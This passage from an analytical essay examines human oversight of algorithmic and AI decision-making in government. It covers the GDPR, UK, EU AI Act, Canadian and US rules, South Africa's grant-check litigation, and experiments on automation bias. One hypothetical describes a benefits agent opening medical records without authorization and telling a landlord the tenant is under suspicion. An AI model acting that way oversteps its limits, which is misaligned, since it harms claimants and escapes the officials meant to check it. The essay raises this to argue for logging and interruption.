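In the systems discussed so far, people could usually identify a rule or a score and ask who was responsible for it. The AI agents that governments began to explore in 2025 and 2026 choose some of their own steps. For example, a city's agent might receive a claim for housing support and classify the tenancy agreement as doubtful. It might then search two databases, write to the landlord and, after getting no reply, draft a refusal for an official to sign.

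Designers choose the agent's instructions, the databases it may open and the actions it may take, but no designer decided that it should write to this landlord. So some of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis traced to designers now lies in how the model handles each case. Bovens and Zouridis suggested, among other remedies, that agencies publish their decision trees so that citizens could check them. An agent may have no such tree, and citizens would need a record of what it did in each case instead. But an agent could also be less rigid than older software. For example, it could read a driver's letter about a missing traffic sign and pass the case to someone with the power to cancel the fine.

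The official who signs the refusal may be more dependent on the system than one who sees only a score. She has a file with documents and reasons, but the agent chose what went into it. If it overlooked a message in which the landlord confirmed the tenancy, she won't find that out from the file. To have reasons of her own, she needs access to the original records and time to telephone the claimant or the landlord.

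Vredenburgh's worry about uniformity is more serious if many agencies build their agents on the same few general-purpose models. For example, a tendency to distrust handwritten tenancy agreements could then appear in housing, tax and immigration offices at once. Agencies can instruct their agents to be stricter or more lenient, but Schmitz and Bryson think such artificial personalities cannot replace people's differing convictions, because an operator can so easily change an agent's personality.

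Chains of delegation also become longer and harder to follow. Schmitz and Bryson note that agents can obtain services from other systems, or from people outside the organisation. A minister may then be the principal of an agency whose software delegates work to a company the minister has never heard of.

Agents fit Floridi and Sanders's thin definition better than a fixed formula does, because they act without a prompt for each step and can adjust their behaviour. They also come closer to what List had in mind, since they pursue goals over many steps and can produce arguments about what a rule requires. Neither point answers Schmitz and Bryson's objection. The city can still rewrite the agent's instructions, erase its memory or run a thousand copies, so the agent has nothing lasting to lose from a penalty. On the relational view, the pressure to treat agents as responsible will increase,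 because an agent that writes letters and apologises for delays seems more like a colleague than a risk score does.

Functional evaluation becomes harder because the agent's steps must be checked as well as the final result. The refusal of housing support may be correct even if the agent opened medical records without authorization or told the landlord that the tenant was under suspicion. The official could compare the refusal with the law and find nothing wrong. To catch such a breach, the city would have to log each step and give someone the power to interrupt the agent before it sends the letter.

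## What do laws require of the human in an administrative decision?

When an official signs a refusal drafted by software, her part in the decision determines which legal rules apply in many countries, even though she may know little about how the software reached it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents on the human's role. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools that score criminal defendants or, in Allegheny County, families.

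Green found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict or attach conditions to decisions made "solely" by a machine, and twelve of these give people a right to have a human review the decision afterwards. Fourteen stress the official's discretion, including all ten documents on the American tools, whose developers and users emphasised that staff could overrule a score. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin gave much the same reason for allowing judges to consult risk scores in sentencing. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input, because a person can take part in a decision without affecting it.

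None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three components in them. The official must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, and she must understand how it works. She must also weigh its recommendation against all other relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm, so she needs the independent reasons that van den Hoven thought such officials often lack.

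Green objects that these documents give no standard for judging whether a particular review is meaningful. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions do not apply to most high-stakes government uses, because a person already makes the final decision. An agency that does fall under the restrictions can avoid them by adding someone to approve whatever the system produces. Green also doubts, based on experimental evidence, that officials can oversee algorithms as these policies expect.

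### Decisions by machine alone

The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as the refusal of a benefit. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 bans such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it.

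There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A benefits office will usually have to rely on the third. According to the court, the safeguards must include at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to challenge the decision. A parliament can therefore let software refuse benefits, as long as an official will look at the case when a claimant asks.

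The SCHUFA case began when a lender turned down a woman, known as OQ, after receiving a negative report from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how much each counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

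The CJEU ruled that Article 22 can still cover SCHUFA. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise OQ could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had decided nothing, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

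The same problem can arise when a government buys scores from a supplier. Suppose caseworkers refuse 98 of every 100 housing claims that score above 80. On the court's reasoning, the score may well be the decision, even though a caseworker signs each refusal. If they refuse 60 of every 100, the answer is much less clear, because the court set no threshold. The court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023). An authority therefore needs records of how often its staff depart from a score. Even these records can be ambiguous, because officials who examined every file carefully would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

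The ruling gives less protection to people whom a model only selects for a check. If the Dutch ministry is right that officials never saw the childcare model's score, they could not have drawn on it at all.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU, and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

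An authority no longer needs an exception to automate most significant decisions, but it must tell the claimant about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Strict conditions still apply if the authority uses sensitive data, such as a claimant's health or ethnic origin. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the change a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The Data Protection Act has parallel rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), but under those rules a legal effect makes a decision significant only if the effect is adverse.

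These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also, with parliament's approval, make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful, so they could exclude rubber-stamping or accept a very light check.

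LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out in its advice on automated decisions that human review therefore has two legal functions. If a person meaningfully reviews a decision before it is made, these rules don't apply to it. When the rules do apply, review after the decision is one of the safeguards they require.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what a reviewer needs. She should:

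- review the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- consider the data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision. If a manager checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated. Typing in the claimant's details does not count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system, because designers do their work long before anyone makes a claim.

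The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on its draft guidance about automated decisions on 29 May, but its 13 November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so clearer guidance is needed.

The draft may affect the Department for Work and Pensions, which says that its model for Universal Credit advances involves no automated decision-making. But no official looks at the requests that the department approves automatically, and the ICO treats approving a benefit as having a legal effect, just like refusing one. Under the draft's wording, those approvals are probably solely automated decisions, although few people will want to contest them.

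The draft's exclusion for simple rules is a more serious problem. It exempts systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as a payment system that rejects cards the business does not accept. An agency could argue that a formula like Robodebt's income averaging is such a rule, which would leave the calculation that produced Robodebt's false debts outside the safeguards. The better reading is that averaging does evaluate personal information, because it assigns people fortnightly earnings they never reported. The final guidance could clarify this.

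### The duty to inquire

British officials also have duties older than data protection law. A decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held this in the 1970s when it ruled against an education secretary who had tried to make the council in Tameside go ahead with a reorganisation of its schools.

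*AI in local decision making*, by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, applies this duty to councils that use AI. A council may struggle to show that it took a decision properly if it cannot explain where an important input came from, or whether that input is relevant and of good quality. For a caseworker who sees a risk score of 83, reasonable steps might mean reading the claimant's payslips. Her department might have to find out how often such scores are wrong.

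Unlike Articles 22A to 22D, the duty applies regardless of how much a person is involved. But judges give decision-makers wide latitude over how much to investigate, and usually intervene only if no reasonable authority would have thought the inquiries made were sufficient.

Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) considers how public law applies to two AI tools in the British asylum system, one that summarises applicants' interviews and another that searches information about their countries. It finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions. It also tests them against the government's own AI principles, which include "meaningful human control at the right stage". The opinion is lawyers' advice published by a digital rights group, and no court has to follow it. But it raises a real problem, because even a caseworker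 with full authority over the outcome may never learn that an applicant mentioned an arrest if she reads only the summary.

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to help decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to help grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes many uses in policing and migration. An authority cannot take a system off the list merely by adding a human reviewer. The Act exempts AI that does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only performs a preparatory task, but never AI that profiles people.

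Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice with too little checking. For some systems that identify people from faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

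Article 26 requires the deployer, here the public authority using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. The Act does not say how much time a reviewer needs. Giving a well-trained caseworker full authority but only two minutes for each file might satisfy most of the wording, although two minutes is arguably not enough support.

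These duties do not bind benefits offices yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act will also leave out much of the simplest software. A system counts as AI only if it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not be covered.

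### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, bases the human's role on a decision's likely impact, which the department itself assesses. In the 2021 wording quoted by Green, decisions likely to have a high or very high impact "cannot be made without having specific human intervention points", and a human must make the final decision. For decisions with less impact, a department may let the system decide alone. Requiring a human to make high-impact decisions protects people with a lot to lose better than a right to ask for a human afterwards, but an official who signs without reading the file could still be said to have made the final decision.

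American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The agency must then assess the likely impact, train its staff adequately, provide suitable human oversight, and let the people affected appeal and the public comment. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

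The Department of Homeland Security has not classified several tools as high-impact, even though the memorandum presumes that they are. Its reason is that staff do not fully rely on the AI's output when they decide or act. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a loophole. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that has brought many cases against the Trump administration.

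One of the tools is a border surveillance tower that scans the landscape, estimates whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. The department says the tower is not high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to something it has learned to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Even an encounter that ends without an arrest can affect a migrant's rights and safety.

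Froude also argues more broadly that people cannot forget an AI's output once they have seen it, so it always influences what they do next. This goes too far as a reading of the memorandum. Under it, almost any AI that informed an official about something important would be high-impact, and the label would no longer distinguish an alert that sends officers to a place from minor background information.

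The argument about the towers is more convincing. When agents arrive, they can see whether the tower detected a person or a cow, so they may have independent grounds for an arrest. But they had no independent grounds for going to that spot, and they cannot review the places where the tower raised no alert. The department's reason also does not fit the definition, because a decision can have more than one principal basis. Staff may rely on an output heavily enough to meet the test without relying on it fully.

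### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | What the human must be able to do | Who must ensure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision by automated means alone, which can include a score that others draw on strongly | Intervene when the person asks, and consider her objections | The body that takes the decision or calculates the score; a legislature that authorises the decision must provide safeguards |
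| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person asks, and consider her objections | The authority responsible for the decision |
| *Tameside* duty | A British public authority's decision, with or without AI | Obtain the information needed to answer the right question | The decision-maker |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A use on the high-risk list, from December 2027 | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | The provider, through design; the deployer, through staffing, training and support |
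| Canada's directive | A federal decision with high or very high impact | Intervene at set points and make the final decision | The federal department |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Use the system with adequate training and provide suitable oversight | The federal agency, unless its chief AI officer waives the requirement |

### South Africa's automated grant

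In a South African case, a court rejected automated checks without requiring an official to make each decision. The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves. The grant was R350 a month and is now R370, or about US$23. From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software compared their details with records from the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund and other bodies, and also checked how much money had entered their bank accounts. If the results conflicted, the bank check prevailed.

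Applications fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million between March and April 2022, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The checks do not explain the whole drop, because the government also cut the monthly income limit from R595 to R350. It later raised the limit to R624 to settle another lawsuit.

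The bank check could not distinguish income from other payments, so if a woman's sister lent her R700 for a funeral, the loan could put her over the limit. The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants complained that the check also counted money twice when one member of a household passed it to another. The other records were often out of date. In a 2021 report that the two organisations cited, researchers estimated that old employment data could cause the system to reject 35 per cent of eligible applicants.

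The woman could not explain the loan on appeal because the rules barred new evidence. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the organisations' claim that 99 per cent of appeals failed. An appeal on the same information is likely to repeat any mistake in the original decision, so the failure rate does not suggest that the original decisions were right.

The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for such a large scheme. It argued that without the check, the state would in effect pay everyone who applied, including people who did not need the money. But the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

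In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala found for the two organisations. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that Twala declared regulations invalid, including those authorising the bank and database checks. The judge also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. People who appealed would be able to submit new evidence, according to *Breaking barriers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken.

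The organisations sought orders for better definitions of income, reliable checks and fairer appeals. None of these orders would have required an official to decide each application. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that checks without human review miss the context of people's informal livelihoods. They are right, but an official who could see only the total paid into an applicant's account would also miss that context.

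The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that complying could cost up to R139 billion a year, and a judge questioned whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government has put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the court rules.

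### Tracking and tracing in the rules

The benefit program that divided a woman's quarterly pay by three failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to what she earned each month. The GDPR and the UK GDPR let her ask for an official to intervene, and the official can correct her result, but the program will keep making the same mistake with other claimants.

The *Tameside* duty could help those other claimants. If claimants repeatedly proved the program wrong and the agency still kept stopping payments, it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to inform itself. The AI Act, the Canadian directive and the American memorandum give officials a chance to correct the result before it does harm, but only if they have the payslips or other independent evidence.

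The South African judgment deals with tracking most directly because it rejects the checks themselves, and it also bears on whose reasons a system should follow. According to the IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the court found that the checks were "designed to exclude eligible people". This is the winning side's account, and the Treasury says the checks exist to exclude people who are not entitled. If the IEJ is right, the system tracked the government's wish to limit spending quite well, and in doing so departed from the law on who should receive the grant.

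The AI Act does the most to ensure that somebody understands the system, which the tracing condition requires. The provider must make the system's limits clear to the people who oversee it, and the deployer must choose overseers with suitable training. But neither article requires the overseers to know that they will have to answer for the results, which is the other half of the condition. Canada's directive makes it clear that a person made the final decision in a high-impact case, so she can expect questions about it, but her signature does not show that she understood the system. The American memorandum also requires training, but an agency can avoid the requirement by denying that the AI was a principal basis for its staff's actions.

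In its draft, the ICO asks for training, authority and a record of what the reviewer did, but only for the person who reviews the individual case. These requirements cover much of the tracing condition. The programmer who chose to divide by three and the manager who approved it do not count as involved, even if they are the only people who could have foreseen the error. The *Tameside* duty can apply to the authority's decision to adopt the program, but it does not require the authority to name someone who understands it. The SCHUFA ruling places legal duties on the organisation that calculates a score and therefore knows most about it. That organisation could meet those duties without any one employee understanding both how the score works and what happens to people who get a bad one.

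## Can officials exercise the control they are given?

Laws that require a human to take part in a decision mostly rely on her noticing when the system is wrong. The main reason to doubt that she will is automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's advice too little. Green, who reviewed both the experiments and the policies, describes two kinds of mistake that result. An official makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by stopping a benefit when payslips support the claimant. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system gave no alert.

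Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide any of the kinds of oversight the policies require. His review dates from 2022, before language models were widely used in offices, but researchers have since tested benefits staff who use them.

### Benefits staff and language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. They came from nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps and other benefits, so they advise claimants but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, such as whether a claimant could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one had no chatbot suggestions, and the other 94 saw one beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves, so they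 could vary how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

The chatbot helped on average. Caseworkers on their own got 49 per cent of the questions right, and those with chatbot suggestions got 70 per cent. Those with the best chatbots, which made at most two mistakes, got 76 per cent.

But wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, especially on easy questions they could have answered alone. Among the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot answered 75 per cent of the easy ones correctly, compared with only 30 per cent for those who saw a wrong suggestion.

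Caseworkers also rejected much good advice. Copying the best chatbots would have produced a score of at least 96 per cent. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got 35 per cent wrong. They could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and the correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary noticeably with the chatbot's quality.

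Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look up the rule, which they could have done in an office. Only about half the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third of the caseworkers also failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers have many demands on their attention in real life too.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied eight adjudicators who decide claims at Colorado's labour department. The adjudicators worked on past unemployment claims, in some weeks with a language model and in others without. The model suggested points to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or the employer. Six members of the department's quality team then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

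All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. The quality team showed no clear preference for the questionnaires written with its help. The sample was small, and the trial measured how well adjudicators drafted questions, not whether they caught wrong advice. Still, the trial shows that an agency should not treat staff satisfaction with a tool as evidence that their work has improved.

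### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations on whether to stop a benefit, and 50 of them are wrong. If the agency followed them all, it would make 50 errors. Now officials review every case. They correct a share *d* of the 50 wrong recommendations and wrongly overturn a share *f* of the 950 right ones. The number of errors is then

50(1 − *d*) + 950*f*.

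This is less than 50 only if 50*d* is greater than 950*f*, so *d* has to be more than 19 times *f*.

| Wrong ones corrected (*d*) | Right ones overturned (*f*) | Errors removed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 100% | 6% | 50 | 57 | 57 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 10 | about 5 | about 45 |

Officials who catch every wrong recommendation still make things worse if they also overturn 6 per cent of the right ones. They do some good even if they catch only a fifth of the wrong ones, as long as they hardly ever overturn a right one.

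This becomes harder as the system becomes more accurate. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, *d* would have to be only four times *f*. In general, the condition is met when more than half of the overrides are correct. An agency can check this by following up a sample of overrides.

The Los Angeles caseworkers fell far short of the 19 to 1 ratio. On the 35 questions that Gosciak and colleagues compared, they answered correctly 18.5 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and incorrectly 27 per cent of the time when it was right. At those rates, officials reviewing the 1,000 recommendations would correct about nine wrong ones and spoil about 257 right ones. The comparison is rough, because these questions were harder than most casework and someone who rejected a wrong suggestion could still pick another wrong answer. Still, the gap is large enough that an agency with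 an accurate system should not assume that review will reduce its errors.

### What an acceptance rate of 95 per cent means

Outside experiments, researchers can rarely measure *d* and *f*, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. They can usually measure only how often officials accept the recommendations.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner. An officer asks her set questions and enters the answers, and the software produces a risk score that helps determine what protection she gets. Officers may depart from the score but accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report in The Star. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same figure to a 2014 study.

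Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, concludes from this figure that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm. An account of the audit on the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. According to an article reposted there, the interior ministry, which had refused Eticas access to its data, objected that the audit rested on 31 interviews, while police had made more than five million assessments. The objection weakens the finding about overwork but barely affects the 95 per cent figure, which Spanish officials have themselves given to reporters.

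Prisons in Catalonia use a comparable system, RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high and informs decisions on leave and parole. Psychologists, social workers and other staff enter the data, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the rating fits. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports the official in charge as saying that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95 per cent of cases.

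These figures alone do not prove rubber-stamping. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would overturn the 50 wrong recommendations and accept the other 95 per cent. A reviewer who overturned 50 cases at random would have the same acceptance rate, but on average she would correct two or three mistakes and add 47 or 48, nearly doubling the number of errors.

RisCanvi's accuracy does not explain very well why staff agree with it so often. An outside researcher calculated from official data published in 2014 that 82 per cent of the algorithm's predictions of reoffending had been wrong. But a prisoner who does not reoffend may still have been a real risk, so validators should not necessarily have changed every rating that proved wrong. Staff may also have agreed with the results because they had put their own judgement into the answers they entered.

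More overrides would not necessarily have helped the prisoners. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. Green finds that judges in the United States often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and that this has led to excessive detention. London police using live facial recognition trusted the system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

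### Which errors matter

The break-even calculation gives every error equal weight, which would be absurd in the VioGén cases. If police overestimate the danger to a woman, they waste some patrols, but if they underestimate it, she may die. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Judges reviewed 98 of these killings and found that 55 of the victims had been scored as negligible or low risk.

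The scores still have some use. More than half of the deaths in the review were of women with low scores because most women had low scores. In late 2024 they made up about 85 per cent of the women in active cases, so a woman with a low score was less likely to be killed than one with a high score.

Suppose that of the 50 wrong recommendations in the example, ten leave a woman in serious danger without protection and 40 give protection to women who do not need it. Officers reviewing the cases find six of the ten. Because they are cautious, they also send patrols to 60 other women who would have been safe without them. Total errors rise from 50 to 104, but six more women in danger are protected. The review is worthwhile if missing a woman in danger is more than ten times as bad as protecting someone needlessly, and few people would deny that it is.

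In a benefits office the comparison is closer, but the two kinds of error still differ. An agency can often recover an overpayment, but a family evicted after its benefits were wrongly stopped cannot easily get its home back. Before an agency can say whether its reviewers are doing well, it has to decide how much each error matters, which is as much a political judgement as a statistical one.

### Whose errors get corrected

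It also matters who suffers the errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, in an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or an ordinary one that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

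Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in only 55 per cent of cases, but their rejections did not remove the discrimination. This may be because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. If a bank's system turns down a foreign applicant with a modest income, the refusal may look reasonable, and the unfairness shows only when someone compares it with hundreds of other cases. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The study's participants worked for companies, but a benefits official who reviews one claim at a time faces the same difficulty.

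Overseers can also add their own prejudices. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to assess teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not defer more to an algorithm's prediction than to a human expert's, so the experiment found no automation bias in that sense. People may still follow bad advice from either source.

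A further experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. When they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they found neither bias. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

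Selective adherence can make an even-handed system unfair. Suppose the system wrongly recommends stopping the benefits of 100 Dutch-born and 100 foreign-born claimants. If officials reject the recommendation for 40 of the Dutch-born claimants and 20 of the foreign-born, their review reduces errors for both groups but creates a disparity that the system did not have. Something similar seems to happen in American courts. Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

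### Where staff did catch errors

The best-known evidence that officials can exercise control comes from Allegheny County, whose child welfare staff use risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues evaluated the tool in 2020 and found that staff were able to override many of its erroneous scores. Green reports this finding but also cites evidence that wrong algorithmic advice makes experts' judgements worse.

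The difference may depend on who takes part and what they are asked to do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through an online job platform for tasks they knew and cared little about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Others tested people with relevant training on tasks that were not part of their work. Automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such tasks.

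The Allegheny staff fit this pattern. They were doing their own job with real families, and according to the county, their supervisors had full discretion over which calls to investigate. The Los Angeles caseworkers were professionals too, but many of the questions were unfamiliar, no client would suffer from a wrong answer, and they could not check the rules. They had few of the independent reasons that van den Hoven thought an official needs to contest a system.

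In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested the effect of risk scores in child protection by randomly assigning households to two groups. For one group, a social worker looked up the children's scores and read them aloud to colleagues discussing the referral. For the other, the team followed nearly the same procedure without hearing the scores. Access to the scores improved decisions and reduced disparities.

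In that trial a team discussed each case, so several people who knew the work could catch a doubtful score, unlike one official working through a queue of files. The trial also compared people using an algorithm with people working without one, whereas the break-even calculation compares people using an algorithm with the algorithm alone. People using an algorithm can do better than both, but they don't always. Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers did much better with a good chatbot than without one, but much worse than the chatbot alone.

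### Time, blame, skill and staff

People skimp on checking because it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. People with a favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections.

In an office, targets determine how much time an official can spend on each case. A caseworker who must clear sixty files in a working day of seven and a half hours has seven and a half minutes for each. If it takes fifteen minutes to telephone a claimant and record the answer, thirty calls would fill her whole day and leave no time for the other thirty files. She may have full authority to overrule the system, but in most cases she does not have time to gather the evidence she would need to do so.

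The Colorado trial suggests that adjudicators might write better questionnaires if they had more time. For the same cases, the quality team also compared the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI in the trial to those the department had actually sent. The team preferred the trial versions in 56 per cent of comparisons and the department's in 26 per cent. The trial adjudicators had no backlog, which may explain the difference, but Magesh and colleagues point out that these adjudicators may also have been better than average, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

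Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. If a caseworker pays a claim with a risk score of 83 and it turns out to be fraudulent, she is on record as having ignored the warning, whereas if she follows the score and an honest family loses its rent money, she can say that she relied on the system. An agency makes this imbalance worse when it demands written reasons only from staff who disagree with the system. The same fear could push officials to override in the harsher direction. A judge may face public anger for releasing a dangerous defendant, but few people hear about a harmless defendant who stayed in jail, and this may partly explain why American judges detain people whom an algorithm would release.

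Officials can also lose the skills they need to check a computer's decisions. Green cites research showing that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and weaken people's abilities. A caseworker who used to calculate entitlements herself knows that a seasonal worker's income varies, but a successor who has only approved the computer's figures may see nothing odd in an average. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, warns that such tools can erode institutional knowledge and add to staff workloads, although governments usually introduce them to save effort.

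Some public bodies do not know which AI systems they should be overseeing. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others about AI in British public services, with a focus on children with special educational needs. Interviewees said that council staff secretly used ChatGPT and pasted confidential case notes into it. One said that council traffic to the site showed well over a thousand users a month. If a social worker secretly drafts an assessment this way, her manager does not know to ask how she checked it. Interviewees also described gaps in human accountability and a workforce that was not ready for AI.

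Staff cuts make it harder for officials to exercise control. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that his department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. He called the practice "untenable in our industry or in government" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff.

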